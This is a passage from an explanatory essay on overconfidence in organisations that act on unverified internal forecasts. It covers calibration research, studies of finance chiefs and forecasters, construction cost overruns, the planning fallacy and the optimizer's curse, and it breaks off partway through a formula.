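# Overconfidence in organisations that act on unverified internal forecasts

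## What counts as acting on an unverified internal forecast?

An internal forecast is a prediction that people make inside the organisation that will act on it. For example, a rail company predicts what a new line will cost, a drug maker predicts how many patients will buy a treatment, and a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models predicts how capable and safe the next one will be. Every large organisation acts on such predictions. Many do little harm when they prove wrong, because someone notices in time and changes course. They are dangerous when leaders stake a great deal on a forecast that only its authors have examined, and discover the error too late to change course.

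An organisation acts on an unverified internal forecast when four conditions are all met. The forecast comes from inside the organisation. It is unverified, meaning that nobody independent of the forecasters has tested it and the forecasters cannot point to a record of similar forecasts that came true. Leaders use it to justify a commitment, which is a step that is hard or impossible to reverse, such as closing the old factory or signing an order they cannot cancel. Finally, if the forecast is wrong, the losses are large and often fall on people who had no say in the decision.

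A case that lacks any of these features does not count. A shopkeeper who orders too many umbrellas on a hunch has acted on an untested forecast, but she can sell the extras at a discount. Airline dispatchers calculate how much fuel an aircraft needs to cross an ocean, and lives depend on the result, but they can check their method against thousands of earlier flights. A consultant hired and paid by the project team does not count as independent, even if he wrote none of the forecast. An unverified forecast may still be correct, and some are worth acting on.

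The definition should include losses to outsiders because they affect how reliable a forecast must be to justify acting on it. Suppose a launch earns a company £10 million if its forecast is right and causes £20 million of damage if it is wrong. Counting everyone's losses, the launch makes a net gain on average only if the forecast is more than two-thirds likely to be right. If customers bear £15 million of the damage, the company loses only £5 million when the forecast is wrong, so it gains on average if the forecast is more than one-third likely to be right. Its leaders can therefore act sensibly in the company's interests while relying on a forecast too weak to justify the launch when everyone's losses are counted.

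### Forecasts, targets and promises

Many figures that circulate in an organisation look like forecasts but aren't. In *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, the software engineer Steve McConnell (2006) defines an estimate as a prediction of how long a project will take or how much it will cost. A target states what the business would like, such as a version to show at a trade fair in May, and can be out of reach even if it is mandatory. A promise is an undertaking to deliver particular functions, at a particular quality, by a particular date. (McConnell calls this a "commitment", but a promise can be easy to break, unlike a commitment in the sense of an irreversible step.) The OTexts textbook chapter *Forecasting, planning and goals* makes much the same division between forecasts and goals, and adds that businesses too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

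Scenarios and sales claims can also be mistaken for forecasts. A scenario describes one way the future might go, without claiming how likely it is; a company can prepare for the failure of its main supplier without expecting it. A sales claim is meant to persuade, and its wording is often too vague to refute. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 people and found that most took a "real possibility" to mean anything from about 20% to about 80%. Politicians favour such language because it is safer. Moore and Bazerman (2022), in *Leadership & overconfidence*, give the example of Joe Biden, who promised to "build back better" rather than name a rate of economic growth that he might miss. A usable forecast specifies an outcome, a date and a probability, so that someone can later mark it right or wrong.

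McConnell warns that executives who ask for an estimate often want a promise, or a plan for hitting a target. In an invented example, the chief executive of a company that makes card terminals for shops says in October that the new model has to be on sale by 1 June, before the summer season. This is a target, but he asks the head of engineering for an estimate. Her own forecast is mid-August, but she understands that he wants to know how to reach June, so she draws up a plan that meets the date if three things happen: the chip supplier delivers on time, the terminal passes its security certification at the first attempt, and the software team loses nobody. She thinks each of these is about 60% likely. If they are independent, the chance of all three happening is about 22%.

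The project office copies the date into its schedule but leaves out the conditions. The finance team needs a month from which to count revenue, so it takes June from the schedule and labels the column "forecast". The sales team promises June to two retail chains. In January the board reads that management forecasts a launch on 1 June, and votes to shut the old terminal's production line in May. No one has lied, but the chance of a June launch is still about one in five, because nothing anyone has learnt since October makes it more likely. O'Reilly's *Software Estimation Tips*, a list drawn from McConnell's book, advises anyone who sees a single figure to ask how probable it is. If a director had asked, someone would have had to go back to engineering for the answer.

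*Software effort estimation terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, 2005) describes two years of records from a Norwegian software company. Researchers had asked whoever was responsible for each project to write down the "most likely" effort, but most of the estimates were something else, such as the most likely effort plus a safety margin, or a figure worked back from the price agreed with the customer. On average, projects with a true most-likely estimate took 11% more effort than forecast, while projects with a margin in the estimate took 8% less. Once the researchers removed the margins, the second group had also overrun by about 10%, so the two groups had estimated about equally well and differed only in what their numbers meant.

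The same confusion appears in textbooks and research on estimation. Grimstad and his co-authors checked eight popular textbooks and found only one, an earlier book by McConnell, that made clear what its estimates were estimates of. Among 23 research papers on the accuracy of estimates, they found two. They also cite earlier studies in which mixing estimation with budgeting and bidding made the estimates less realistic. Even a forecast that comes true may look accurate only because the team cut work to meet it. One of the three had worked on a project whose supposedly immovable deadline slipped by two weeks, and the team then finished on time by cutting its testing.

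### Three forms of overconfidence

People who call a leader overconfident may mean any of three things, which Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* using the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated her performance. A student who thinks she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is close to the truth. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and twenty scored above five, they were too sure. Those students were pessimists, so overprecision is not the same as optimism.

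The terminal company would show overestimation if it expected to sell 100,000 terminals when it will sell only 60,000. It would show overplacement if it believed without good reason that its terminal was better than the rival's, and overprecision if it forecast sales of between 95,000 and 105,000 with no grounds for so narrow a range.

The three forms of overconfidence do not necessarily occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University 18 short quizzes each, some easy and some hard. On the hard quizzes, participants overestimated their scores, averaging 0.71 correct answers out of ten but believing they had got 1.50. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated their scores, averaging 8.86 but believing they had got 8.64. When comparing themselves with other people, they showed the opposite pattern, tending to place themselves too low on hard quizzes and too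 high on easy ones.

Moore and Healy explain the reversal by what people know about their own scores and about other people's. Suppose a student expects to score five on a quiz. It turns out to be very hard, and she finishes with a rough feeling that she got one answer right, which is her actual score. She does not fully trust the feeling, so her estimate is a weighted average of the two numbers, *w* × 5 + (1 − *w*) × 1, where *w* is the weight she gives her original expectation. If *w* is a quarter, she guesses two. She knows even less about how others did, so her guess for them stays closer to five, at perhaps three. She therefore overestimates her own score but believes that she did worse than everyone else.

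If the same logic holds in organisations, leaders who attempt something unusually difficult may overrate their chances even if they don't think they are better than their competitors, so their modesty about competitors doesn't show that they are realistic about the plan. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were judging a quiz they had just taken. Moore and Healy expect the reasoning to carry over to judgments of profit or completion time, but they did not test this in their experiment.

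Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. When researchers ask people for a range they are 90% certain contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the right answer less than half the time. Moore and Healy report that rewording the question changes the size of the error but does not produce excessive doubt. They acknowledge that their theory does little to predict when overprecision will occur. Moore and Bazerman think it is especially harmful in leaders, because those who are too sure of their own judgment see less need to consult advisers and experts. They are therefore also less inclined to have their forecasts tested.

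### Calibration, and what one miss can prove

To detect overprecision, someone has to record how confident the forecaster said they were and how often they turned out to be right. Calibration is the match between the two. In an example from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if 30% of the events to which he assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run.

If a planner gives 90% confidence to each of twenty forecasts, about eighteen should come true if she is well calibrated. If only twelve do, her forecasts have been right 60% of the time. Bad luck is a poor explanation if the forecasts are independent, because twenty forecasts that were each 90% likely would produce twelve or fewer successes only about once in 2,400 such sets. But if all eight misses were caused by the same late supplier, they are closer to one piece of bad luck than to eight.

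The gap can reverse a decision. If the launch earns £10 million when it succeeds and loses £20 million when it fails, it makes £7 million on average at a true 90% chance of success but loses £2 million on average at 60%. Her record is not enough to tell which form of overconfidence she has. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision are the same on yes-or-no quiz questions, and this also applies to yes-or-no forecasts. She would have to forecast quantities, with ranges, to tell them apart.

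If the planner had claimed certainty, one miss would have refuted her. A miss at 90% would not, because a perfectly calibrated planner who makes twenty such forecasts has an 88% chance of missing at least once. It would still be some evidence of overconfidence, since a miss is four times as likely from a planner whose 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time as from a calibrated one. An observer who began by thinking that one planner in five is this overconfident should therefore move to about even odds. If she had said 99%, the miss would have been forty times as likely from the 60% planner. The weight of a miss thus depends on how sure the forecaster claimed to be, which is one more reason to record the probability in writing. A single success at 90% is weaker evidence in her favour, because it is only one and a half times as likely from a calibrated planner as from the overconfident one.

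An organisation cannot solve this by looking up the true probability. *Calibration of probabilities*, a 1982 research review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, describes the subjectivist view that a probability is a degree of belief, with no correct value in the world to compare it with. The difficulty is worst for rare events. *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, by Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), argues that calibration is hard to assess for presidential elections and that incentives may affect how much uncertainty forecasters admit to. A chief executive may make a decision that risks the whole company only once or twice in a career. The only usable series may then be smaller forecasts, such as those for milestones and quarterly sales, and good calibration on these does not guarantee good calibration on the big one.

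### Bad decisions and bad luck

How good a decision is depends on what the decider knew, or could have found out, when making it. The outcome also depends on chance. Most people accept this in principle but still judge decisions by their results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told twenty students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would end his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

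The result from the original twenty students has held up in a larger sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, using preregistered hypotheses, and found a gap of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The gap may have grown partly because each participant saw only one version of the story, while the original students saw all of them and could repeat an earlier answer. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated the decision lower when the patient died.

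Baron and Hershey allow that a bad outcome is fair evidence of a bad decision when the judge cannot see what the decider knew, and more so when deciders have a motive to mislead about it. If nothing else is known, they write, it is reasonable to suspect that bad decisions led to a space-shuttle accident. Outsiders who judge a company are often in this position, since they see the failure but not the forecast. The outcome justifies only suspicion, though. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, complains that stories of overconfident leaders who failed rarely rest on any assessment made beforehand, and that a general tendency to feel better than average does not explain why someone pursued a disastrous merger. The complaint also applies to Moore and Bazerman. They say overconfidence played a key role in the sinking of the *Titanic*, the Vietnam War and the 2008 financial crisis, and they may be right,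 but the disasters themselves cannot establish it.

Better evidence starts with a forecast that was recorded and dated before the outcome and that gives a probability or a range. Memory is not an adequate substitute, because people who know an outcome overstate how likely it had seemed beforehand, as Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. A series of comparable forecasts, including those that proved right, makes a count like the planner's possible. Without such a series, the next best evidence is what other people concluded from the same information at the time. If the head of engineering gave a June launch a one-in-five chance, and the chief executive read her reasons and still put it at nine in ten without new facts of his own, the case against him would be strong even if the terminal reached the shops on time.

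That last case depends on whether he believed the nine-in-ten figure. In January 2020 President Donald Trump said his administration had the coronavirus "totally under control"; in March, as Moore and Bazerman recount, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that he had wanted to play it down. Public assurances like this are poor evidence of what a leader thinks. Private notes and precautions are better evidence. If a chief executive tells the board to expect June but quietly pays to keep the old production line available until September, he has misled the board about his confidence. If he gives up the line without arranging another backup, he probably meant what he said.

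## How accurate are leaders' forecasts, and do errors change what they do?

A single failed forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster, so the best evidence on leaders comes from large sets of forecasts that researchers could later mark right or wrong. Researchers have such sets for corporate finance chiefs, professional economists and national security officials. All three groups were much too sure of their answers, although the degree of overconfidence depends on how far ahead they were looking and how researchers measured it. There is less evidence that this overconfidence changes what organisations do.

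### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Duke University surveyed senior finance executives at American companies, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter between June 2001 and March 2011. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 of their forecasts of the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Each executive also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time.

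The executives' average range ran from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns ran from a loss of 13.4% to a gain of 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. An executive with no view about the coming year could have given roughly that historical range, but only 3.4% of executives gave a wider one.

The return fell below the executives' ranges 30.5% of the time and above them 33.2% of the time, which is the pattern of overprecision, not optimism. The executives widened their ranges when options prices implied a turbulent year, mostly by lowering the bottom figure, but they didn't widen them enough. In the more turbulent half of the quarters, the return landed inside the range only 23% of the time.

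These forecasts provide fewer independent tests than there are forecasts, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and one-year forecasts made three months apart overlap. The survey covers only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the 36% figure at about eight percentage points, so the gap between 36% and 80% is still far too large to be due to chance. Even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey replied, but the researchers found no sign that the more overconfident ones were more likely to reply.

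Finance chiefs' habit of giving narrow ranges seems to extend from the stock market to the forecasts on which their companies act. This weakens a more serious objection, that predicting the stock market is not their job and they may be realistic about their own companies. In one survey in 2007, the researchers asked for the expected return on the company's own investments that year, again with a low and a high figure. The 331 usable answers implied a standard deviation of about 5%, while the return on invested capital at listed American companies had recently had a standard deviation of 36.5%. This comparison is rough, because nobody could observe how the projects turned out. However, executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects.

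Experience does little to reduce overconfidence. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David, Graham and colleagues found that chief financial officers widen their forecast ranges after market returns fall outside them. But people who start with a strong conviction give each new result little weight, so they adjust too little and remain overconfident.

### Economists who forecast for a living

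Economists should do better, since forecasting is their profession and they can soon check their forecasts against official statistics. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, they assign probabilities adding up to 100% to ranges of growth or inflation. One economist might give a 50% chance to growth between 2% and 3%, and spread the rest over the neighbouring ranges.

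In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Campbell and Moore examined 16,559 of the survey's forecasts, going back to 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists surveyed were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), reports little evidence that they were biased towards optimism about the economy.

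Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found more mixed results in the same survey. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), he compares the square of each forecaster's error with the variance implied by that forecaster's own probabilities. If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, the average ratio is one. For forecasts made from 1982 to 2022 that looked between one and two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, which means errors were typically about 1.4 to 2 times as large as the forecasters expected. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so forecasters were slightly more accurate than they expected. The estimates are imprecise. For growth, the overconfidence is statistically clear only beyond six quarters, and for inflation Del Negro cannot rule out good calibration at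 any horizon.

The two analyses cover different years and score errors differently. One counts hits, so if a forecaster favoured the range from 2% to 3%, growth of 3.1% is as much a miss as growth of 7%. The other squares the errors, which penalises the near miss very little and the large one heavily. This may explain part of the disagreement, though probably not all of it.

For organisations, the difference between long-range and short-range forecasts matters more than the average across them. A company that orders a factory due to open in eighteen months has to predict demand more than a year ahead, and Del Negro finds that economists are overconfident when forecasting one to two years ahead. The company has already spent the money by the time the opening is a few months away and its forecasters judge their own uncertainty realistically.

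### National security officials

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions of advanced military education, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. This produced 63,130 judgments.

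When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Some instead chose from a list of phrases that American intelligence agencies use, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

Friedman also calculated the officials' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and about two-thirds of them scored worse than 0.25. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores.

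For example, suppose an official gives each of ten statements a 90% chance of being true, and six are true. Her squared error is 0.01 for each of the six true statements and 0.81 for each of the four false ones, so her average score is 0.33, where lower is better. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. With the same knowledge, she could have said 60% each time and scored 0.24.

In another experiment in the survey, half the officials judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but over 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110% on average. People apparently find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. A board that asks only whether a plan will succeed may therefore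 lean towards yes before anyone has argued for the plan.

Friedman then tested a short training exercise. Before the survey, he showed some randomly chosen officials a graph of how overconfident earlier participants had been, and told them that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 of officials who did not see the material. Nearly all the improvement came from greater caution. The gain was worthwhile for about two minutes' work, but the trained group still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% every time. Friedman tested each official only once, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted until their next real decision.

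The survey measured quick, intuitive answers, mostly to questions about existing facts. Overconfidence was even greater in the smaller set of questions about the future, though those questions may have been harder. Officials presumably take more care over real assessments, and the evidence from those is less consistent. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit. The unit's analysts were less certain than their record justified, so telling them to be more cautious would have made their forecasts worse.

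Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament about world politics, also did much better than Friedman's officials. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) concluded that confidence roughly matched accuracy over three years. The tournament's organisers scored every forecast, whereas every class in Friedman's study said such feedback was new to them. Scoring may well help, but it can't be enough, because the economists receive regular feedback too.

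### Cost overruns in large projects

Surveys don't show whether people are more careful when real money depends on the answer. Large construction projects are a way to test this, because someone had to forecast the cost before the work was approved, and the final bill is usually on record.

The best-known comparison of forecast and actual costs is *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, published in 2002 by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl. They compared the inflation-adjusted final construction costs of transport projects on several continents with the forecasts at the time of the decision to build. The great majority cost more than forecast. Railways had the largest average overrun and roads the smallest, and they found no sign that forecasts had improved over the decades.

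Railway costs mostly exceed the forecast, which points to a bias in one direction, whether the planners fooled themselves or shaded the figures to win approval. Finance chiefs who are merely overprecise about the stock market miss in both directions. If the planners were merely overprecise, about as many railways would come in under budget as over it.

In information technology (IT), the average cost overrun hides much of the risk. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier compared budgets with final costs for a large set of IT projects. The average overrun was fairly ordinary, but a minority of projects ran over enormously, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Suppose ten companies each start a £10 million project, nine finish on budget, and the tenth spends £40 million. The average overrun is 30%, though no company overran by that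 amount. A large government department with hundreds of projects could set aside 30% for each and be roughly covered. A small company with one project would not need the reserve nine times out of ten, and might go bankrupt the tenth time.

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised the transport findings in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018). They objected that the size of an overrun depends on the baseline, the earlier figure with which researchers compare the final cost. Suppose a government approves a railway at £1 billion, then adds two stations and signs a construction contract for £1.4 billion. If the finished line costs £1.5 billion, the overrun is 50% measured from the approval but about 7% measured from the contract. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that using the early baseline counts changes to the project as estimating errors. They also argued that the sample could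 not support general claims about infrastructure because it was not random.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*. They defended using a consistent baseline and accused their critics of mixing baselines and relying on unrepresentative data. They accepted that projects change after approval, but argued that this doesn't excuse the forecast, because past projects changed too and planners should have allowed for it. They therefore recommended reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects.

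Flyvbjerg's baseline, the forecast at approval, is better for judging whether leaders commit to projects based on bad forecasts. The minister relied on the £1 billion figure when she approved the railway, and she could not have known the later contract price. The contract price is the right baseline for judging whether the builder controlled its costs. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui still have a point about changes that leaders freely choose. If the government added the stations because it thought they were worth the money, part of the extra £500 million paid for something the original forecast never covered.

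The objection about samples is harder to settle because researchers can study only the projects whose records they can obtain. In 2002, Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that well-run projects probably keep better records, so any bias in their sample would make overruns look smaller than they are. That is plausible, but they could not check it against the projects missing from their sample. The tendency to overrun is therefore better established than the exact size of the overruns.

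An overrun also doesn't prove that the forecast changed the decision. Suppose a railway is forecast to cost £1 billion but costs £1.5 billion. If its benefits are worth £2 billion, the government should build it at either price, and the error matters mainly to whoever has to fund the extra cost. If the benefits are worth £1.3 billion, a correct forecast would have stopped the project. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from cost overruns alone. They also need to know the benefits and what the decision-makers would have done with better figures.

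### Do overconfident leaders act differently?

A finance chief loses nothing by giving too narrow a range in a survey. To see whether those who do so also spend more boldly, Ben-David and colleagues matched the survey answers to the accounts of the companies they could identify. They ranked executives' overprecision by how narrow their ranges were compared with those of others answering in the same quarter. Companies whose finance chief was one standard deviation more overprecise than average about ten-year returns invested an extra 0.6% of their assets a year, about 7% more than the average of 8.7%. Overprecision about one-year returns had no clear link with investment, but it was associated with more debt, an extra 1.3 percentage points of assets compared with an average of 22.5%.

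The effects are modest, and only two of the four links were statistically clear. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because a company inclined to invest and borrow might choose a bold finance chief. The researchers looked for hints in what happened when a new finance chief arrived. Investment rose more when the new chief was overprecise about ten-year returns, but a board that had already decided to expand might hire such a person. The researchers do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

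Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used chief executives' decisions about their share options to judge whether they were overconfident. These options give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy 100,000 shares at £10 each, and the price rises to £20. She can use the options, sell the shares and make a £1 million profit. If she waits and the price falls back to £10, she gets nothing. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so she has good reason to take the money and invest it elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate inferred that executives who repeatedly kept such valuable options were too confident about their companies' future.

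In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Malmendier and Tate found that investment depended more on company cash flow under overconfident chief executives than under others. They proposed that overconfident executives think the stock market undervalues their companies, which makes them reluctant to sell new shares. In their account, these executives therefore invest freely when the company has cash and cut back when it doesn't. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident chief executives were also more likely to buy other companies, especially when they could pay without raising outside money. Investors reacted worse to the announcements of these purchases than to those of other acquisitions.

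An executive might keep her options for reasons other than overconfidence. She might have good inside information, but Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, executives gained no more by waiting than they would have by cashing in earlier and buying a stock market index. Superior information therefore looks like a poor general explanation. She might also enjoy risk, want to delay a tax bill, or fear that investors would take a sale as a bad sign. A taste for risk could explain a bold acquisition as well as the unused options, although it does not obviously explain why she would avoid issuing shares. Malmendier and Tate also classified executives by whether the business press described them as confident or cautious, and found similar patterns. This gives some support to the overconfidence explanation, but journalists may call an executive confident because she has been buying companies.

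Even if the options do reveal overconfidence, it is a different kind from the finance chiefs'. Ben-David and colleagues say that Malmendier and Tate study overconfidence in the sense of thinking oneself above average, whereas their own survey measures forecast ranges that are too narrow. A chief executive could keep her options because she expects the share price to double, while accepting that it might halve. Both sets of results link confidence to bold corporate policy, but neither confirms the other.

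In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues asked volunteers to play the leaders of rival countries in a crisis. Before playing, the volunteers predicted how well they would do. On the whole their predictions were too optimistic, and the players with the highest expectations were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident and more aggressive than women.

The order of events makes it unlikely that players became confident because their attacks had succeeded. But the researchers did not decide who would be confident, so something else about the players could have caused both the confidence and the attacks. For example, a player who already planned to attack first might have expected to win because of that plan. A stronger test would give randomly chosen players flattering results from a practice round and see whether they then attacked more than the others.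 The players also risked very little, and had no general or finance minister to tell them their plan was poor.

### From one person's confidence to an organisation's decision

Real leaders usually have such advisers, but it is unclear whether they help. Friedman reviews research in which groups with varied opinions corrected their members' errors, and other research in which like-minded groups made them worse. Leaders can also base a major decision on an intuition that has barely been examined. Friedman cites historians' accounts that senior officials in George W. Bush's administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on the assumption that American forces could easily stabilise the country afterwards.

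Most calibration studies record what one person believed, often about a matter on which that person had nothing to decide. Studies of project overruns come closer to organisational decisions, since a government or company approved each project, but they seldom record how confident the approvers were. Few studies of either kind follow a single forecast from the person who made it, through each version that colleagues passed on, to the vote it was meant to inform. Researchers who attempted this would also need the proposals that leaders rejected to tell whether forecast errors affected decisions, since a company that approves every plan makes the same decision whether the forecast is accurate or wild.

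A survey of individuals would also fail to show what went wrong at the card-terminal company. Its head of engineering and directors could all have scored perfectly on Friedman's test, and the forecast would still have lost her conditions before the board voted.

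## Why do approved plans rest on forecasts that are too optimistic?

Railways usually cost more than planners forecast, and overprecision alone can't explain why. Researchers have proposed three explanations. Planners may concentrate on their own plan and ignore how similar plans turned out. Organisations may choose the plans whose estimates happen to contain favourable errors, even if estimates across all plans are right on average. Or promoters may deliberately skew their figures to win approval. A leader who sees only the disappointing result can't tell which of these happened, and may accuse honest staff of lying.

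### The inside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculums, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm and nobody used the book.

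Fox already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. He had based it on the details of the plan, an approach that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the inside view. Kahneman's question led him to take the outside view, which bases a forecast on the results of a group of similar past cases, called a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for forecasts that are close to the best case even though the results of similar projects should have led the planners to expect worse.

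The inside view tends to make forecasts optimistic, not just inaccurate, because plans leave out interruptions. Kahneman's team extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the rest and written when the members were keenest. They did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic disputes that followed, and could not have listed them in advance. Suppose a project faces fifty independent possible mishaps, each with a 3% chance of happening and delaying it by several months. A planner is right not to expect any particular one, but the project has only about a 22% chance of avoiding all fifty, and lucky surprises seldom make up the lost time.

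This is a single anecdote, and Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's range and the final eight years a fluke. It still helps separate the explanations, because the members gave their estimates privately, as an exercise, when they had no approval to win and no rival plan to beat. It is therefore unlikely that they deliberately understated the time needed, or that a contest between estimates favoured the optimistic ones, although people who join a project probably believe in it more than those who stay away.

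Treating a project as unique can also make managers too cautious. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision-makers forecast too boldly because they neglect past results, and choose too timidly because they neglect the other gambles they will take in future. A project with an even chance of gaining £2 million or losing £1 million gains £500,000 on average, but a manager who expects blame for a loss may turn it down. If twenty managers each accept such a project and the results are independent, the company loses money overall only about 6% of the time. In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) criticise similar caution about smaller bets, such as a coin toss that pays $1,100 or costs $1,000.

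Optimistic forecasts and timid decisions can offset each other. The £2 million project is worth taking on average if its chance of success is better than one in three, but a timid manager might insist on 80%. He would reject the project on a realistic forecast of 60% but approve it on an inflated forecast of 85%. Correcting the forecasts without correcting the timidity could therefore leave the company worse off. This argument defends optimism only when the company can spread its risks over many projects. If the company is staking its survival on one factory, it doesn't have nineteen other projects to absorb the loss, and the manager's caution may be right.

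### The optimizer's curse

Even if planners overcame the planning fallacy and their estimates were right on average, the plans their employers approved would still tend to disappoint, because the highest estimate among the options is likely to be an overestimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

For example, a company might compare three warehouse designs, each of which would bring in £20 million. The company doesn't know this and relies on its analysts' estimates. The errors in these estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £10 million. The company picks the design with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of three such estimates is 0.85 standard deviations above the truth, so the chosen design appears to bring in £28.5 million. If the warehouse costs £25 million to build, the company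 expects to make £3.5 million but will lose £5 million.

With ten designs, the average overestimate rises to 1.54 standard deviations, and the winner appears to bring in £35.4 million. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that puts the overestimate at about two standard deviations with thirty designs. The overestimate grows because each extra design adds another chance of a large favourable error, even though the warehouse the company gets is no better.

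The curse does not depend on the options being equally good or on the errors following a bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, because the company chose the highest estimate. The chosen option's true value, on the other hand, can't be higher than the best option's true value. It follows that

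chosen option's estimate − its true value ≥ best option's estimate − its true value.

The right-hand side averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side must average zero or more.

The average overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.21. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally reported overestimates of only 0.22 and 0.05, because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly than first reported as the options' values move further apart, and a company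 that usually picks the best option can still expect too much from it.

The curse is weaker when the options share errors. If all three warehouse designs rely on the same forecast of online shopping, a mistake in that forecast raises or lowers the three estimates together and gives no design an advantage. But the company is still exposed to the shared mistake, and comparing the designs won't reveal it.

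Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the naive estimate of an option's value, while the choice itself may be sound. If the company must build one of the warehouses and its estimates are equally reliable, the one with the highest estimate is still its best choice. The company goes wrong if it uses the inflated figure to decide whether to build at all, or how much to borrow.

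Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine the estimate with what the company would have believed without it. The prior mean is the average true value of options of this kind, and the prior variance measures how widely their true values differ. The error variance measures how unreliable the estimates are. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate, or posterior mean, is

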